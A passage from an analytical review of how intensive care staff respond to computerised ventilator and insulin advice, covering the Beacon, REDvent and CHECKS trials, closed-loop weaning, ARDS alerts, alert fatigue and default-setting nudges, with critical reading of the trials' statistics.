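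The task was also unusual, because intensive care physicians do not normally prescribe an hourly dose of vasopressor. They set a blood pressure target, and the nurse adjusts the drug to meet it. In practice, advice about doses would therefore often reach the nurse first, and the physician might hear of it only when the nurse disagreed.

Finally, participants made one decision for each patient and never learned the outcome. On a ward, a clinician who follows the advice sees whether the patient's blood pressure rises, and over months forms an opinion of the system. The clinician may then check the advice less carefully if it is usually good, or stop reading it if it is often poor. Participants saw only six cases in an afternoon, which is too few to develop either habit.

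## Bedside trials of ventilator recommendations and automatic control

Two randomised trials of the Beacon Caresystem recorded how staff responded to its ventilator advice over days or weeks. One took place in general intensive care in England. The other enrolled patients with ARDS in Britain, France and Austria during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both trials, Beacon was connected to every patient, but staff could see its advice for only about half of them.

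### How Beacon weighs its options

Beacon takes readings from a flow and gas sensor in the breathing tubing and from a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates oxygen saturation. Nurses type in arterial blood test results. The software adjusts its equations for the lungs, blood chemistry, breathing drive, metabolism and circulation until they reproduce the patient's measurements. *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin* (Patel, Mumby and colleagues, 2024) calls the fitted model a "digital twin" of the patient.

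Beacon then looks for the settings with the lowest total penalty. Suppose it compares three tidal volumes for a patient now receiving 500 mL. The penalties below are invented, and a real comparison would include more risks.

| Tidal volume | Penalty for acidic blood | Penalty for lung pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mL | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 450 mL | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 400 mL | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Beacon would advise 450 mL. A clinician who gave acidity twice the weight would get totals of 11, 12 and 16, and would stay at 500 mL. The clinician would disagree with Beacon even though both had read the patient's measurements correctly.

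The screen shows the current and suggested settings side by side, with the predicted effects. It also plots the penalties on a colour-coded hexagon, so a clinician can see which risks the advice would reduce and which it would increase. After someone changes a setting, Beacon measures how the patient responds, refits the model and calculates new advice. It advises on FiO2, PEEP, tidal volume or breath pressure, breathing rate and pressure support. It can also suggest another blood test or a spontaneous breathing trial, which tests whether the patient can manage with little or no help from the ventilator.

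### Uptake in patients with ARDS

The ARDS trial, DeVENT, randomised 95 patients in three ICUs between March 2020 and May 2021. Staff could see Beacon's advice for 48 of them. About half of the 95 patients received extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and removes carbon dioxide. Beacon's model doesn't account for gas exchanged outside the lungs, so the system gave no advice during ECMO.

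Patel and colleagues looked only at advice to change a setting and checked what happened in the two hours after it appeared. They calculated a percentage for each patient and reported the median across patients. The bracketed ranges cover the middle half of patients.

| Advice on | Patients | Followed | No change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiO2 and PEEP | 34 | 65.7% (40.0–72.7) | 25.0% (12.5–40.0) |
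| Pressure control and rate | 19 | 60.0% (0–71.4) | 33.3% (13.3–83.3) |
| Tidal volume and rate | 7 | 61.5% (14.3–83.3) | 50.0% (9.5–66.5) |
| Pressure support | 21 | 43.8% (0–60.0) | 39.6% (0–54.5) |

In pressure control mode, the ventilator delivers each breath at a set pressure. The medians in a row may not add up to 100% because each column's median can come from a different patient.

Uptake varied widely between patients. The lower end of the range was zero for both pressure support and pressure control, so for each, staff followed none of the advice in at least a quarter of the 21 patients. A typical rate of 44 or 60% therefore combines patients whose staff used Beacon regularly with patients whose staff hardly used it.

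When staff did not follow advice, they mostly left the settings alone. For both pressure control and pressure support, the median share of advice after which staff moved the setting in the opposite direction was zero. Patel and colleagues report a median of 12.1% for FiO2 and PEEP, but this figure is unreliable because they give both quartiles as zero, and a median cannot lie outside its quartiles. For tidal volume, the median was 16.7%, based on only seven patients.

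Patel and colleagues label advice that led to no change "ignored" in their table, but acknowledge in the discussion that clinicians may not have seen some of it. They attribute much of the lack of response to the pandemic. Lack of training is a less likely explanation, because the research team trained new staff at the bedside and ran refresher courses.

The researchers also counted setting changes in both groups, which gives some indication of how much the advice changed what staff did. Staff followed advice on FiO2 and PEEP most often, but they changed these settings about as often without advice as with it. The median number of FiO2 changes a day was 7.5 in the control group and 8.3 in the advice group, and for PEEP it was 1.1 and 1.3. Staff would probably have made many of the changes that counted as following Beacon without the advice. They followed advice on pressure control and breathing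 rate less often, but it had a clearer effect. Changes to pressure control were more frequent in the advice group (2.3 a day, compared with 0.7 in the control group), as were changes to breathing rate (2.3 compared with 0.9).

The advice on oxygen may still have influenced staff even though the number of changes was similar, since they may have changed the setting at better moments or by better amounts. Patel and colleagues do not report how often staff in the control group did what Beacon would have advised.

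### Whether the advice helped

DeVENT's main outcome was driving pressure, which averaged 13.8 cmH2O with advice and 13.7 without. After adjustment, it was 0.34 cmH2O lower with advice (95% confidence interval 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher). The trial therefore found no benefit, though it doesn't quite rule out the 2 cmH2O reduction it was designed to detect. Average pressures in both groups were already below the common limit of 15 cmH2O, which left little room for improvement.

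Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that applying about 60% of the advice "led to improvements in the patient's physiological state". The evidence for this is weak and consists mainly of two secondary measures, for which lower values are better. The oxygenation index compares the oxygen and pressure going into the lungs with the oxygen that reaches the blood, and the ventilatory ratio measures how inefficiently the lungs clear carbon dioxide.

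The oxygenation index was 1.41 points lower with advice while patients were on pressure support (p = 0.037), but no better in modes where the ventilator controlled every breath (p = 0.81). The researchers tested six secondary measures in the full group: driving pressure measured breath by breath, the mechanical power delivered to the lungs, and the two indices in each type of mode. They did not correct for multiple tests. If Beacon affected none of the six measures and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05. A simple correction for six tests would require p < 0.0083, which the pressure support result does not meet.

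The abstract also reports a significantly better ventilatory ratio but does not make clear that this result comes from a subgroup. The difference was not statistically significant among all patients in controlled modes (p = 0.09). It was significant only among patients who received no ECMO while connected to Beacon (n = 31 for this measure, p = 0.0068). In the same subgroup, the oxygenation index on pressure support also improved (p = 0.001).

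Those two results would pass the stricter threshold, so chance alone is a less plausible explanation for them. But the researchers chose the subgroup after the trial had begun, and membership depended on treatment that patients received after randomisation. The comparison on pressure support also includes only patients who got well enough to start their own breaths. If the advice affected who reached that stage, or when, the two groups would no longer be alike.

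The trial compared having Beacon's advice with not having it, and clinicians in the advice group could also see its measurements and simulations. A nurse might lower the FiO2 because of a reading on the screen, regardless of the advice. Patel and colleagues did not compare similar patients whose staff followed more or less of the advice, so even a real improvement would not show that following 60% of it was the cause.

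More patients died in the advice group (18 of 48, or 38%) than in the group without advice (12 of 47, or 26%). The difference could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 percentage points fewer deaths with advice to 30 points more. The excess was entirely among patients who had ECMO, and Beacon gave no advice during ECMO. Among the other patients, 37% died with advice and 39% without. The advice therefore probably did not cause the excess, but the trial was too small to show that the system is safe.

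### Higher uptake in general intensive care

Uptake was much higher in the English trial. In *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*, Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues (2024) studied 112 patients who had already been on a ventilator for more than 24 hours. Staff followed 88% of Beacon's advice within two hours, made no change after 9%, and moved at least one setting against the advice after 3%.

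Even the 3% overstates outright disagreement. Beacon often recommended two changes together, such as a new tidal volume and a new rate. If staff made only one of them, the analysis could count the whole recommendation as not followed, even when that change was in the advised direction. Half the participants in the sepsis think-aloud study also followed only part of the advice.

Part of the gap between 88% and DeVENT's roughly 60% may come from how the rates were calculated. The 88% appears to pool all the recommendations, while DeVENT took the median across patients. Suppose three patients receive 10, 10 and 100 recommendations, and staff follow 4, 6 and 95 of them. The patients' rates are 40%, 60% and 95%, so the median is 60%, but the pooled rate is 105 out of 120, or 88%. The actual distributions are probably less neat, but the example shows why the two trials' figures should not be subtracted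 from each other.

The settings also differed in ways that could have changed behavior. In the English trial, bedside nurses used Beacon themselves, in hospitals where specialist nurses often adjust ventilators, so the person who saw the advice could usually act on it. The manufacturer and the researchers provided training, local expert users and a 24-hour telephone line for questions. The trial ended in March 2020, so nearly all of it took place before the pandemic. It also excluded patients on ECMO, and many of its patients were less ill than those in DeVENT.

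Despite high uptake, Beacon did not shorten ventilation. Patients spent a median of 10.1 days on the ventilator with it and 9.5 days without it. The researchers stopped recruiting early because of the pandemic, short of the 274 patients they had planned, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

Patients in the Beacon group had fewer episodes of low blood oxygen (44 episodes in 16 patients, compared with 101 in 33 patients). Staff changed FiO2 about twice as often in the Beacon group, 9.6 times a day against 4.5, though the median FiO2 was almost the same in both groups (0.36 and 0.35). Perhaps staff used oxygen at better times without using more of it. However, continuous monitoring showed no significant difference in the time patients spent with a saturation below 88%, which makes the difference in episodes less convincing. The number of episodes was also one of many outcomes in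 a trial that had lost most of its statistical power.

Vizcaychipi and colleagues suggest that some of the 9% of advice that got no response went unnoticed or came when staff had more urgent work. They did not hold regular meetings to go through the advice with staff, because the meetings might have changed the system or the usual care they were comparing it with. As a result, they learned little about why staff left a setting alone.

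### Written rules, from Utah to children's intensive care

Researchers at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City used computers to standardise ventilator care long before Beacon. From 1987 to 1991, they ran a trial comparing conventional ventilation with a treatment that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body. They worried that staff would give more attention to patients on the unfamiliar treatment, which would bias the results, so they used a detailed protocol that gave the same instruction whenever the patient's data were the same. Treatment still varied with patients' blood gases but no longer depended on which clinician was on duty.

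In a randomised trial published in 1999, East and colleagues then tested rule-based ventilator advice in 200 patients with ARDS at several hospitals. According to Vizcaychipi and colleagues, patients whose staff received the advice had better morbidity scores, which measure complications and organ damage, but did not come off the ventilator sooner. The trial shows that hospitals could use rules written at another hospital.

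Later work on children took a similar approach, beginning with written cases. In a survey, paediatric intensive care physicians accepted 80% of a computer protocol's recommendations for the patients described. In usual care, without a computer's advice, clinicians' decisions matched a protocol's only 29% of the time. Physicians evidently found many recommendations acceptable that they would not have thought of or acted on by themselves.

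The 29% is also a rough estimate of how often clinicians' decisions would match a protocol's recommendations without any advice, which most reports of acceptance don't include. Subtracting it directly from a later acceptance rate would be wrong, because the patients, the rules and the definition of a match may differ. But it suggests that a protocol with an acceptance rate well above 29% changes some decisions.

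The next study was a pilot of Real-time Effort-Driven Ventilator Management (REDvent), software designed to protect both the lungs and the diaphragm. The diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, weakens when the ventilator does too much of its work. Clinicians measure the child's breathing effort with a pressure sensor in the esophagus, and REDvent recommends settings intended to keep that effort within a normal range.

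In *Real-Time Effort Driven Ventilator Management*, Hotz, Bornstein and colleagues (2020) used the system with 32 children who had ARDS. Staff followed 76% of the recommendations, according to a summary of the pilot in Physician's Weekly. During the acute phase, they followed 75% of the advice on PEEP and FiO2 and the same share of the advice on breath pressure and rate. During weaning, when clinicians gradually reduce the ventilator's help, staff followed 84% of the advice on pressure support.

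Pressure support was the setting on which REDvent's advice did best and Beacon's did worst. This may be because REDvent gave staff a direct measurement of the child's effort, and clinicians may be more willing to turn the support down when they can see from the sensor that a child is breathing comfortably. The studies also differed in the patients' ages, the hospitals and the pressures of the pandemic, so the measurement is only one possible explanation.

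Hotz and colleagues compared the 32 children with 128 earlier patients matched for age, severity of oxygen problems and immune status. The children treated with REDvent had about six more days alive and off the ventilator. But the earlier patients may have received different care in many other ways, and doctors who know they are testing a new system may watch its patients more closely. The Utah researchers had written their protocol to avoid that bias.

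A later randomised trial at a single American centre gave a fairer comparison. It enrolled 248 children between October 2017 and March 2024, and *NEJM Evidence* published the results in 2025. *Real Time Effort Driven Ventilator Management*, Veeva's listing for the trial, states that children were randomised on enrolment, and that those who failed their first spontaneous breathing trial were randomised again for the weaning phase. Both groups had a standard breathing test every day, so a delay in testing one group could not easily explain a difference in weaning.

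The benefit came from using REDvent early. On the first day of testing, 55% of children in the early REDvent group passed the test or came off the ventilator, compared with 39% in usual care, according to Medical Dialogues' *Pediatric ARDS Study Shows Early Weaning Benefit With Lung-Diaphragm Protective Ventilation* (2025). The early REDvent group had 1.67 times the odds of a shorter weaning period. The median time from the start of ventilation to a successful test was 3.83 days with early REDvent and 4.75 days with usual care. After the second randomisation, there was no significant difference between REDvent and usual care during weaning.

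This pattern fits the idea that protecting the diaphragm matters most before it has weakened. It also means that advice staff accept does not necessarily help patients. In the pilot, staff followed REDvent's advice most often during weaning, when the larger trial found no benefit from it. Some of that advice may have been easy to accept because it matched what staff would have done anyway.

The trial supports the combination of recommendations, effort measurements and attention to the diaphragm. It does not show how much the software itself contributed, because clinicians in the usual-care group did not manage ventilation around the same measurements. It also took place where the system's developers work, and other units may follow the system less closely. A follow-on study, planned for 180 children at eight sites, was recruiting in April 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Clinical Decision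 Support Tool PARDS Pilot*. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for another multicentre trial, in adults with ARDS.

### Why staff followed insulin advice almost every time

Compliance was far higher with a computer protocol for insulin in children's ICUs than in any of the ventilator trials. In *Performance of an Electronic Decision Support System as a Therapeutic Intervention*, Hirshberg, Alexander and colleagues (2021) analysed 100,998 recommendations for 658 critically ill children with high blood sugar. Staff overrode 1,765 of them (1.7%), and for the median child they followed 99.5%.

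The way the software collected responses partly explains this. When a nurse entered a glucose reading, the program, CHECKS, gave an instruction that the nurse had to accept or override. Overriding it brought up a menu of reasons. The instruction arrived when the nurse was already at the computer and thinking about insulin, whereas Beacon's advice could stay on the screen while the nurse did something else. The total probably also includes instructions to leave the infusion unchanged, but DeVENT counted only advice to change something.

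Insulin treatment was also a simpler task, with one main measurement, one main drug, and sugar as the remedy if blood sugar falls too low. A nurse can check within the hour whether the last dose worked. A ventilator recommendation may trade oxygen against pressure, or pressure against acidity, and competent clinicians can weigh these differently.

Perhaps the most important difference was what each trial expected of staff. CHECKS was the treatment under study. It was meant to hold children's blood sugar within one of two target ranges, so every override weakened the experiment. The bedside computers sent their data to a central server every hour, and the coordinating centre could see where compliance was falling and offer training. In the Beacon trials, staff were free to decline the advice, and how often they did was one of the results. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation*,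 a study of automated messages in routine care, found that staff carried out 48% of recommendations within two hours.

Giving nurses more authority seems to have had little effect on compliance. At 17 of the 30 sites that provided information, nurses could change the infusions on the program's advice without asking a physician. Compliance at these sites differed from compliance at the others by too little to matter clinically. Authority could still matter for ventilators. When a trial requires prompt action on every instruction, physicians may confirm the instructions routinely, but they would have less reason to do so if the advice were optional.

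Thirty children, fewer than 5% of the total, accounted for 731 of the 1,765 overrides. Staff followed less than 90% of the instructions for each of these children. Hirshberg and colleagues reviewed the 731 overrides and attributed 89% at least partly to the clinicians, including their judgment, beliefs and working environment, and 29% at least partly to the patient's condition. The menu of reasons was less informative because staff chose "Other" for 63% of overrides across the trial. They chose concern about low blood sugar for 23%.

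That concern turned out to be reasonable. The trial compared a low blood sugar target, 80 to 110 mg/dL, with a higher one, 150 to 180 mg/dL, and the low target caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar without any benefit. Of the 30 children with low compliance, 24 (80%) had been assigned to the low target, compared with 48% of the other children. Staff treating these 30 children departed from the program's recommendations in two ways that would help avoid low blood sugar. They gave less insulin than recommended 24% of the time when blood sugar was very high, and more sugar than recommended 28% of the time when it was very low.

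There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the staff foresaw the trial's result. Most clinicians with patients on the low target followed nearly every instruction, and the 30 children did not have significantly fewer episodes of low blood sugar than the rest. The randomised comparison showed that the program's low target was worse, which could not have been learned from an override rate under 2%. Near-perfect compliance made that comparison informative, but it also meant that about half the children received the worse treatment more consistently.

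### When the ventilator acts by itself

Closed-loop ventilation systems adjust the ventilator themselves instead of recommending changes to clinicians. SmartCare, one of the most widely tested systems, works during weaning. Burns, Meade and colleagues (2009) explain in *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)* that automated weaning repeatedly measures and averages three features of the patient's breathing and adjusts the ventilator's support to match. It also starts spontaneous breathing trials automatically. INTELLiVENT-ASV covers more of the patient's time on the ventilator and also controls FiO2 and PEEP, which its predecessor, ASV, left to the staff.

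In the English trial, an automatic version of Beacon would also have acted on the 9% of advice after which nobody touched the ventilator. Vizcaychipi and colleagues suggest that a closed loop might help there, and they are right if the advice was sound and nobody had seen it. But the 9% could also include advice that a nurse read and chose not to follow, and in a closed loop that nurse would have to intervene. The problem is larger in DeVENT, where staff did not follow between a quarter and a half of the advice for the typical patient. Patel and colleagues write that researchers would need to understand why clinicians and Beacon differed before letting it control a ventilator.

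Clinicians can override a closed-loop ventilator by undoing one adjustment, narrowing the range within which it can act, taking over a single setting such as FiO2, or switching to a manual mode. These overrides differ greatly in how much of the machine's work they reject. Suppose software makes ten adjustments an hour for the first 16 hours of a day. Staff reverse two of these 160 adjustments, then switch the software off for the remaining eight hours. The reversal rate is only 1.3%, but it leaves out the third of the day when the system was off. If the software would have made another 80 adjustments in that time, staff in effect refused 82 of 240, or 34%.

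Staff may leave the automatic mode for reasons other than rejecting its decisions, such as when the patient is going for a scan, a sensor has failed, or the patient has improved enough to come off the ventilator. A useful record would give the hours the system ran as a share of the hours it could have run, and the reason for each exit. Vizcaychipi and colleagues cite one randomised trial that compared the number of manual changes under closed-loop and conventional ventilation, but that count is a better measure of workload than of clinicians' agreement with the system.

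Most of the larger trials instead measured whether automation gets patients off the ventilator sooner. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, a 2015 Cochrane review, found 21 trials with 1,676 participants. In the 16 trials it could combine, automated systems shortened weaning by 30% (95% confidence interval 13 to 45%). Trials of SmartCare alone showed a 28% reduction.

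Results varied widely between the trials behind the average. Weaning was faster with SmartCare in two trials, with 144 and 92 patients. A third, with 102 patients, found no reduction in time on the ventilator, although the less severely ill patients were ready to come off it sooner. A person still has to remove the tube, so the system may save little time if it finds a patient ready overnight and the team waits for the daytime staff. The published summaries do not establish that this happened.

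The largest SmartCare trial, with 300 surgical patients, found no overall reduction either, but it did find one among the 132 who had undergone heart surgery. The Cochrane review found a clear benefit in medical and mixed ICUs and none in surgical populations as a whole. These inconsistent subgroup results make it hard to predict which patients would benefit. The usual care in each hospital may matter as much as the type of patient, because a unit that already tests every patient's breathing daily has less to gain from the machine.

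The evidence for ASV and INTELLiVENT-ASV has similar limits. Patients on ASV spent less time on the ventilator in a trial of 229 medical patients and in another of 97 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Other trials of these systems measured workload or the time patients spent within a desired range of settings. These outcomes are worthwhile but do not show that patients recover sooner. Patel and colleagues note that the trials showing faster weaning excluded patients with ARDS. For those patients, they cite a retrospective study of 51 people with COVID-19, whose driving pressure was lower two hours after a switch to INTELLiVENT-ASV. The study had no control group, so some of that fall might have happened anyway, and two hours is too short to learn whether staff would have kept using automatic control overnight.

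## Alerts, default orders and nudges in routine care

In many of the bedside trials, researchers or manufacturers trained and supported staff. In everyday practice, advice more often reaches staff through the electronic health record, where they already read test results and write orders. It may be an alert, a message that appears when a patient's data meet certain conditions. A hospital can also change the order form, for example by pre-filling the recommended tidal volume. Behavioural scientists call this a *nudge*, because it steers people towards one choice but leaves them free to make another.

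### One alert, step by step

Researchers wrote the early Utah protocols at LDS Hospital. Its parent organisation, Intermountain Healthcare, later built computerised ventilator protocols into the health record used in all its adult ICUs. Once a physician orders the protocols, the software proposes settings, usually to a respiratory therapist, who decides whether to apply them. Use of the protocols in 2018 and 2019 ranged from 6% in one ICU to 91% in another, according to *Multi-factorial barriers and facilitators to high adherence to lung-protective ventilation*.

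Knighton, Kuttler and colleagues then added an alert for patients who might have ARDS and were not receiving lung-protective ventilation. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes its use in 13 hospitals from December 2019 to November 2020.

The software checks for possible ARDS when a patient has a new blood gas result or chest X-ray. For example, if a patient who has been on a ventilator for two days has an arterial oxygen pressure of 70 mmHg at an FiO2 of 0.5, the software divides 70 by 0.5 to get 140 and adjusts the result for altitude. It treats a value of 255 or less as a possible sign of ARDS. It also checks that the patient is an adult, started on the ventilator within the past four days and does not belong to an excluded group, such as patients in palliative care.

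Next, a language-processing program searches the radiologist's report for abnormal shadows in both lungs. If it finds them, the software compares the current ventilator settings with the protocols. If a setting departs from the protocol, an alert appears when a physician or advanced practice provider opens the patient's chart. The alert names the setting and shows the X-ray and blood gas findings.

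The clinician can order the protocol, act on a specific instruction, record that the patient does not have ARDS, or give a reason the protocol is unsuitable. The menu of reasons includes raised pressure in the skull, severe asthma and severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with a box for anything else. Some unaddressed recommendations reappear when the clinician closes the chart.

The alert did not go to respiratory therapists, who usually adjust the ventilator in these hospitals. A physician who agreed with the alert would often have had to pass it on to a therapist, who could not act on it before then.

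The designers tried to limit the number of alerts. The system sent none if care already complied, which avoided an estimated 1,812 alerts, about four in ten of those that a simple ARDS detector would have sent. Each clinician received the alert at most once in a 16-hour shift. If anyone recorded that the patient did not have ARDS, or chose a contraindication, the alerts stopped permanently for everyone treating that patient. This spares colleagues from answering the same question, but a mistaken entry could also stop useful alerts, and a patient who does not have ARDS when the alerts stop may develop it days later.

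### Which recommendations staff followed

The software sent 2,876 alerts containing 3,281 recommendations. Knighton and colleagues counted a recommendation as followed if treatment changed in line with it, usually within two hours. By that measure, staff followed 48%.

| Recommendation | Number | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Protocol already ordered** | **2,162** | **65%** |
| Change the combination of PEEP and FiO2 | 1,918 | 71% |
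| Reduce the tidal volume | 244 | 16% |
| **Adopt the protocol or a mode that fits it** | **1,119** | **14%** |
| Order both the ventilation and oxygenation protocols | 608 | 6% |
| Stop using pressure support at the current high settings | 156 | 41% |
| Consider changing to volume control | 156 | 29% |
| Other | 199 | 5% |

Knighton and colleagues attribute the gap between 65% and 14% to how much clinicians had to change to follow the alert. Where a physician had already ordered the protocol, the alert only refined an existing plan. Elsewhere, following it meant adopting a new way of managing the ventilator, and they think a message alone may not be enough to bring about that change.

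Whether staff follow advice may depend more on which ventilator setting it concerns than on whether the unit has adopted the protocol. Staff followed only 16% of the advice to reduce tidal volume, even though these patients were already on the protocol. Advice on PEEP and FiO2 accounts for almost the entire difference between the two groups, and without it the overall share of advice followed falls from 48% to 14%.

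Staff seem to have responded least to the advice on tidal volume, which is concerning because that advice has the best evidence behind it. Some refusals may have been sensible, for instance if a patient was already very acidotic or was struggling against small breaths.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Knighton and colleagues had no comparison group and state that they did not design the study to show cause and effect. It is probably hardest to tell whether advice caused a change in the case of oxygen, because staff often adjust oxygen anyway. In the control group of DeVENT, the Beacon trial in ARDS, staff changed FiO2 a median of 7.5 times a day without seeing any advice. If changes at that rate came at random times, about 46% of two-hour periods would include at least one.

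Not all of those changes would be in the recommended direction, and real changes tend to cluster, so the share of accidental matches should be lower than 46%. But the Intermountain alert often followed a new blood gas result, when clinicians would review the oxygen settings anyway. Some of the 71% is therefore coincidence, but the data do not show how much.

The number of recommendations also makes the study look larger than it was. The 2,876 alerts came from 455 events, an average of 6.3 each, because several clinicians could receive the same message about a patient. If three of them saw it and one change followed, all three recommendations could count as followed. One large hospital sent about 60% of the alerts, with ten per event compared with three to five at the other large hospitals. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on that hospital's practices and on how many people opened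 each chart there.

Even so, the log covers a year of ordinary work, including nights, weekends and the first months of the pandemic. Clinicians did not have to volunteer for an experiment or think aloud. The contrast between oxygen and tidal volume is based on more than 2,000 recommendations, and a small trial could easily have missed it.

The adherence rates are much weaker evidence of what clinicians were thinking. A clinician who did not order the protocol counts as non-adherent whether they dismissed the message unread, decided that the patient did not have ARDS, or meant to return to the message later.

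Su and colleagues plan to enrol 208 patients with ARDS in nine Chinese ICUs and randomise them to standard monitoring or to a system that alerts staff when tidal volume, driving pressure or another measure crosses a limit. They will record whether staff reviewed each alert, how long that took, what share of recommendations staff followed and how they adjusted the ventilator. These data should distinguish unread alerts from declined ones, but finding out why staff declined will require another source.

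### False alarms and alert fatigue

Knighton and colleagues compared the Intermountain tool's detection of ARDS with expert diagnoses in 73 patients on ventilators. When the tool indicated possible ARDS, it was right 62% of the time. The published rates imply that about 40 patients had ARDS and that the tool flagged about 35 of them, along with about 22 of the 33 who did not. Flagging every patient would have been right 55% of the time, only slightly less often than the tool. The 62% figure is also imprecise because the study had so few patients.

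Only 38% of the events falsely flagged as ARDS led to an alert, because in the rest the patient was already receiving lung-protective ventilation. An alert's advice could be reasonable even when the diagnosis was wrong, since many hospitals now use small breaths for patients without ARDS. But a physician who reads "possible ARDS" about a patient with obvious heart failure has some reason to discount the rest of the message. None of the 22 survey respondents who had received an alert agreed that it shortened the time to diagnosis, and 32% said it helped them choose ventilator settings.

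Repeated false or trivial alerts can cause *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each new alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts becomes a habit, so that clinicians also miss those that could have prevented harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives the example of a large medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed every alert unread would have been wrong about only four of the 48, and those four might not have stood out on the screen. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, after which clinicians accepted it better.

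The number of alerts probably matters as well as their quality, because reading each one takes time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those with fewer than ten, and overrode more of their alerts. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports at a single point in time. Nurses with many alerts may also have sicker patients and less time, which would raise the override rate even without fatigue.

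The timing of alerts can add to the disruption they cause. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, a doctor described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to deal with something else at that moment. The Intermountain alert appeared when clinicians opened the chart, which ensured that it reached someone treating the patient, but that clinician might only have wanted to check a potassium level.

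Fatigue from this alert is unlikely to explain the low response to the tidal volume advice, since 2,876 alerts in a year is about eight a day across all 13 hospitals. Clinicians may have been tired of other alerts in the same record, but that should have reduced their response to the oxygen advice too. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision rather than fatigue.

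### Starting from the recommended setting

Acting on an alert is extra work for a busy clinician. When the recommended choice is the default, only clinicians who want a different one have to do extra work.

*Increasing compliance with low tidal volume ventilation in the ICU* (Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of this idea in a 20-bed unit in Bristol. The researchers set the unit's six newer ventilators to start at a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg if staff had entered the patient's height, or 450 mL if they had not. The six older ventilators started at the factory setting of 520 mL. Nurses took whichever machine was next available, so the choice was close to random.

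Over the first 20 hours, tidal volume averaged 6.10 mL/kg in the 125 patients on the newer ventilators and 6.47 mL/kg in the 182 on the older ones. The difference was small, at 26 mL a breath for a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg, but it lasted the whole period. The newer model may have differed in other ways that affected how staff used it, although the two types had similar functions and screens.

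The same unit had already mounted two large screens on the wall that showed every patient's tidal volume in mL/kg and turned red above 8. Before the screens, tidal volume took an estimated 4.2 hours to fall back below 8 after first exceeding it. This dropped to 1.4 hours in the first year with the screens, 0.95 in the second and 0.66, or about 40 minutes, in the third. Alert fatigue would have lengthened this time from year to year. It may have helped that staff could see the screens without clicking on anything, and that their colleagues could see them too.

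However, this part of the study compared an earlier period with a later one, and only 76 of the 553 patients came from the earlier period. Bourdeaux and colleagues acknowledge that tidal volumes were slowly falling in general, so the screens may explain only part of the reduction. In a later nudge project in Cambridge, *Tidal volume reduction on ICU*, Samanta, Wong and colleagues (2018) reported lower tidal volumes after introducing monitoring software, reference cards on the ventilators and staff reminders. They followed only 22 patients over two weeks, which makes the project a weaker test of whether the effect lasts.

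### A better order and the wrong height

*Implementation of lung protective ventilation order to improve adherence* (Short, Serra and colleagues, 2021) studied a new electronic order for lung-protective ventilation in New York. It compared 1,405 patients from the year before the order with 1,424 from the first year after it and 1,342 from the second. The share who received breaths of 8 mL/kg or less rose from 65% to 73%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of lung-protective ventilation were 1.9 times as high. Adherence rose further in the second year, so the improvement was not a brief response to a new order. However, the study had no comparison group of ICUs that kept the old order, so a general trend towards smaller breaths could explain some of the improvement.

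The order raised adherence to lung-protective ventilation from 44% to 56% in women and from 79% to 86% in men. Women were still much less likely to receive it after the change than men had been before.

Much of this gap probably comes from differences in height. The usual formula for predicted body weight in kilograms is 0.91 × (height in centimetres − 152.4), plus 50 for men or 45.5 for women. This gives 52 kg for a woman of 160 cm and 73 kg for a man of 178 cm. If staff set a familiar tidal volume of 450 mL for both, the woman gets 8.6 mL/kg and the man gets 6.1, even if nobody intends to treat them differently.

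*Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation*, an 11-year study of patients with ARDS in Aachen, Germany, supports that explanation. In the study, 55% of women and 76% of men received tidal volumes within the target. After the researchers accounted for height and other characteristics, tidal volumes were only 0.05 mL/kg higher in women than in men (95% CI −0.27 to 0.38).

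The New York staff had difficulty getting an accurate height and mistrusted the calculated tidal volume, and a default cannot easily remove either obstacle. The two are closely connected because the volume is calculated from height. If someone guesses a patient's height 10 cm too high, predicted weight rises by 9 kg, and a setting of 6 mL/kg delivers 55 mL too much with every breath. Clinicians may also mistrust a correct volume. At 6 mL/kg, the woman in the example should get about 314 mL, which may seem alarmingly little for someone who weighs 90 kg.

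A clinician who doubts the height used in a recommendation has good reason to doubt the recommendation, but if the log records only the override, that doubt will look like resistance to lung-protective ventilation. Providing a tape measure may be a cheap remedy. In *Impact of Providing a Tape Measure on the Provision of Lung-protective Ventilation*, respiratory therapists in an intensive care area within an emergency department received a tape measure and a reminder to use it. More patients then received lung-protective ventilation, although the researchers did not check whether the therapists measured accurately.

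### Randomised tests of nudges

The INPUT trial tested nudges more rigorously, in 12 ICUs at five University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Its protocol, *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2021), shows the screens. One nudge filled in the ventilator mode and a low tidal volume when a clinician opened the order form. Another left the choice open, but clinicians had to write a reason before they could submit an order for a tidal volume above 6.5 mL/kg. A third prompted respiratory therapists for a reason when they documented a setting above the same limit.

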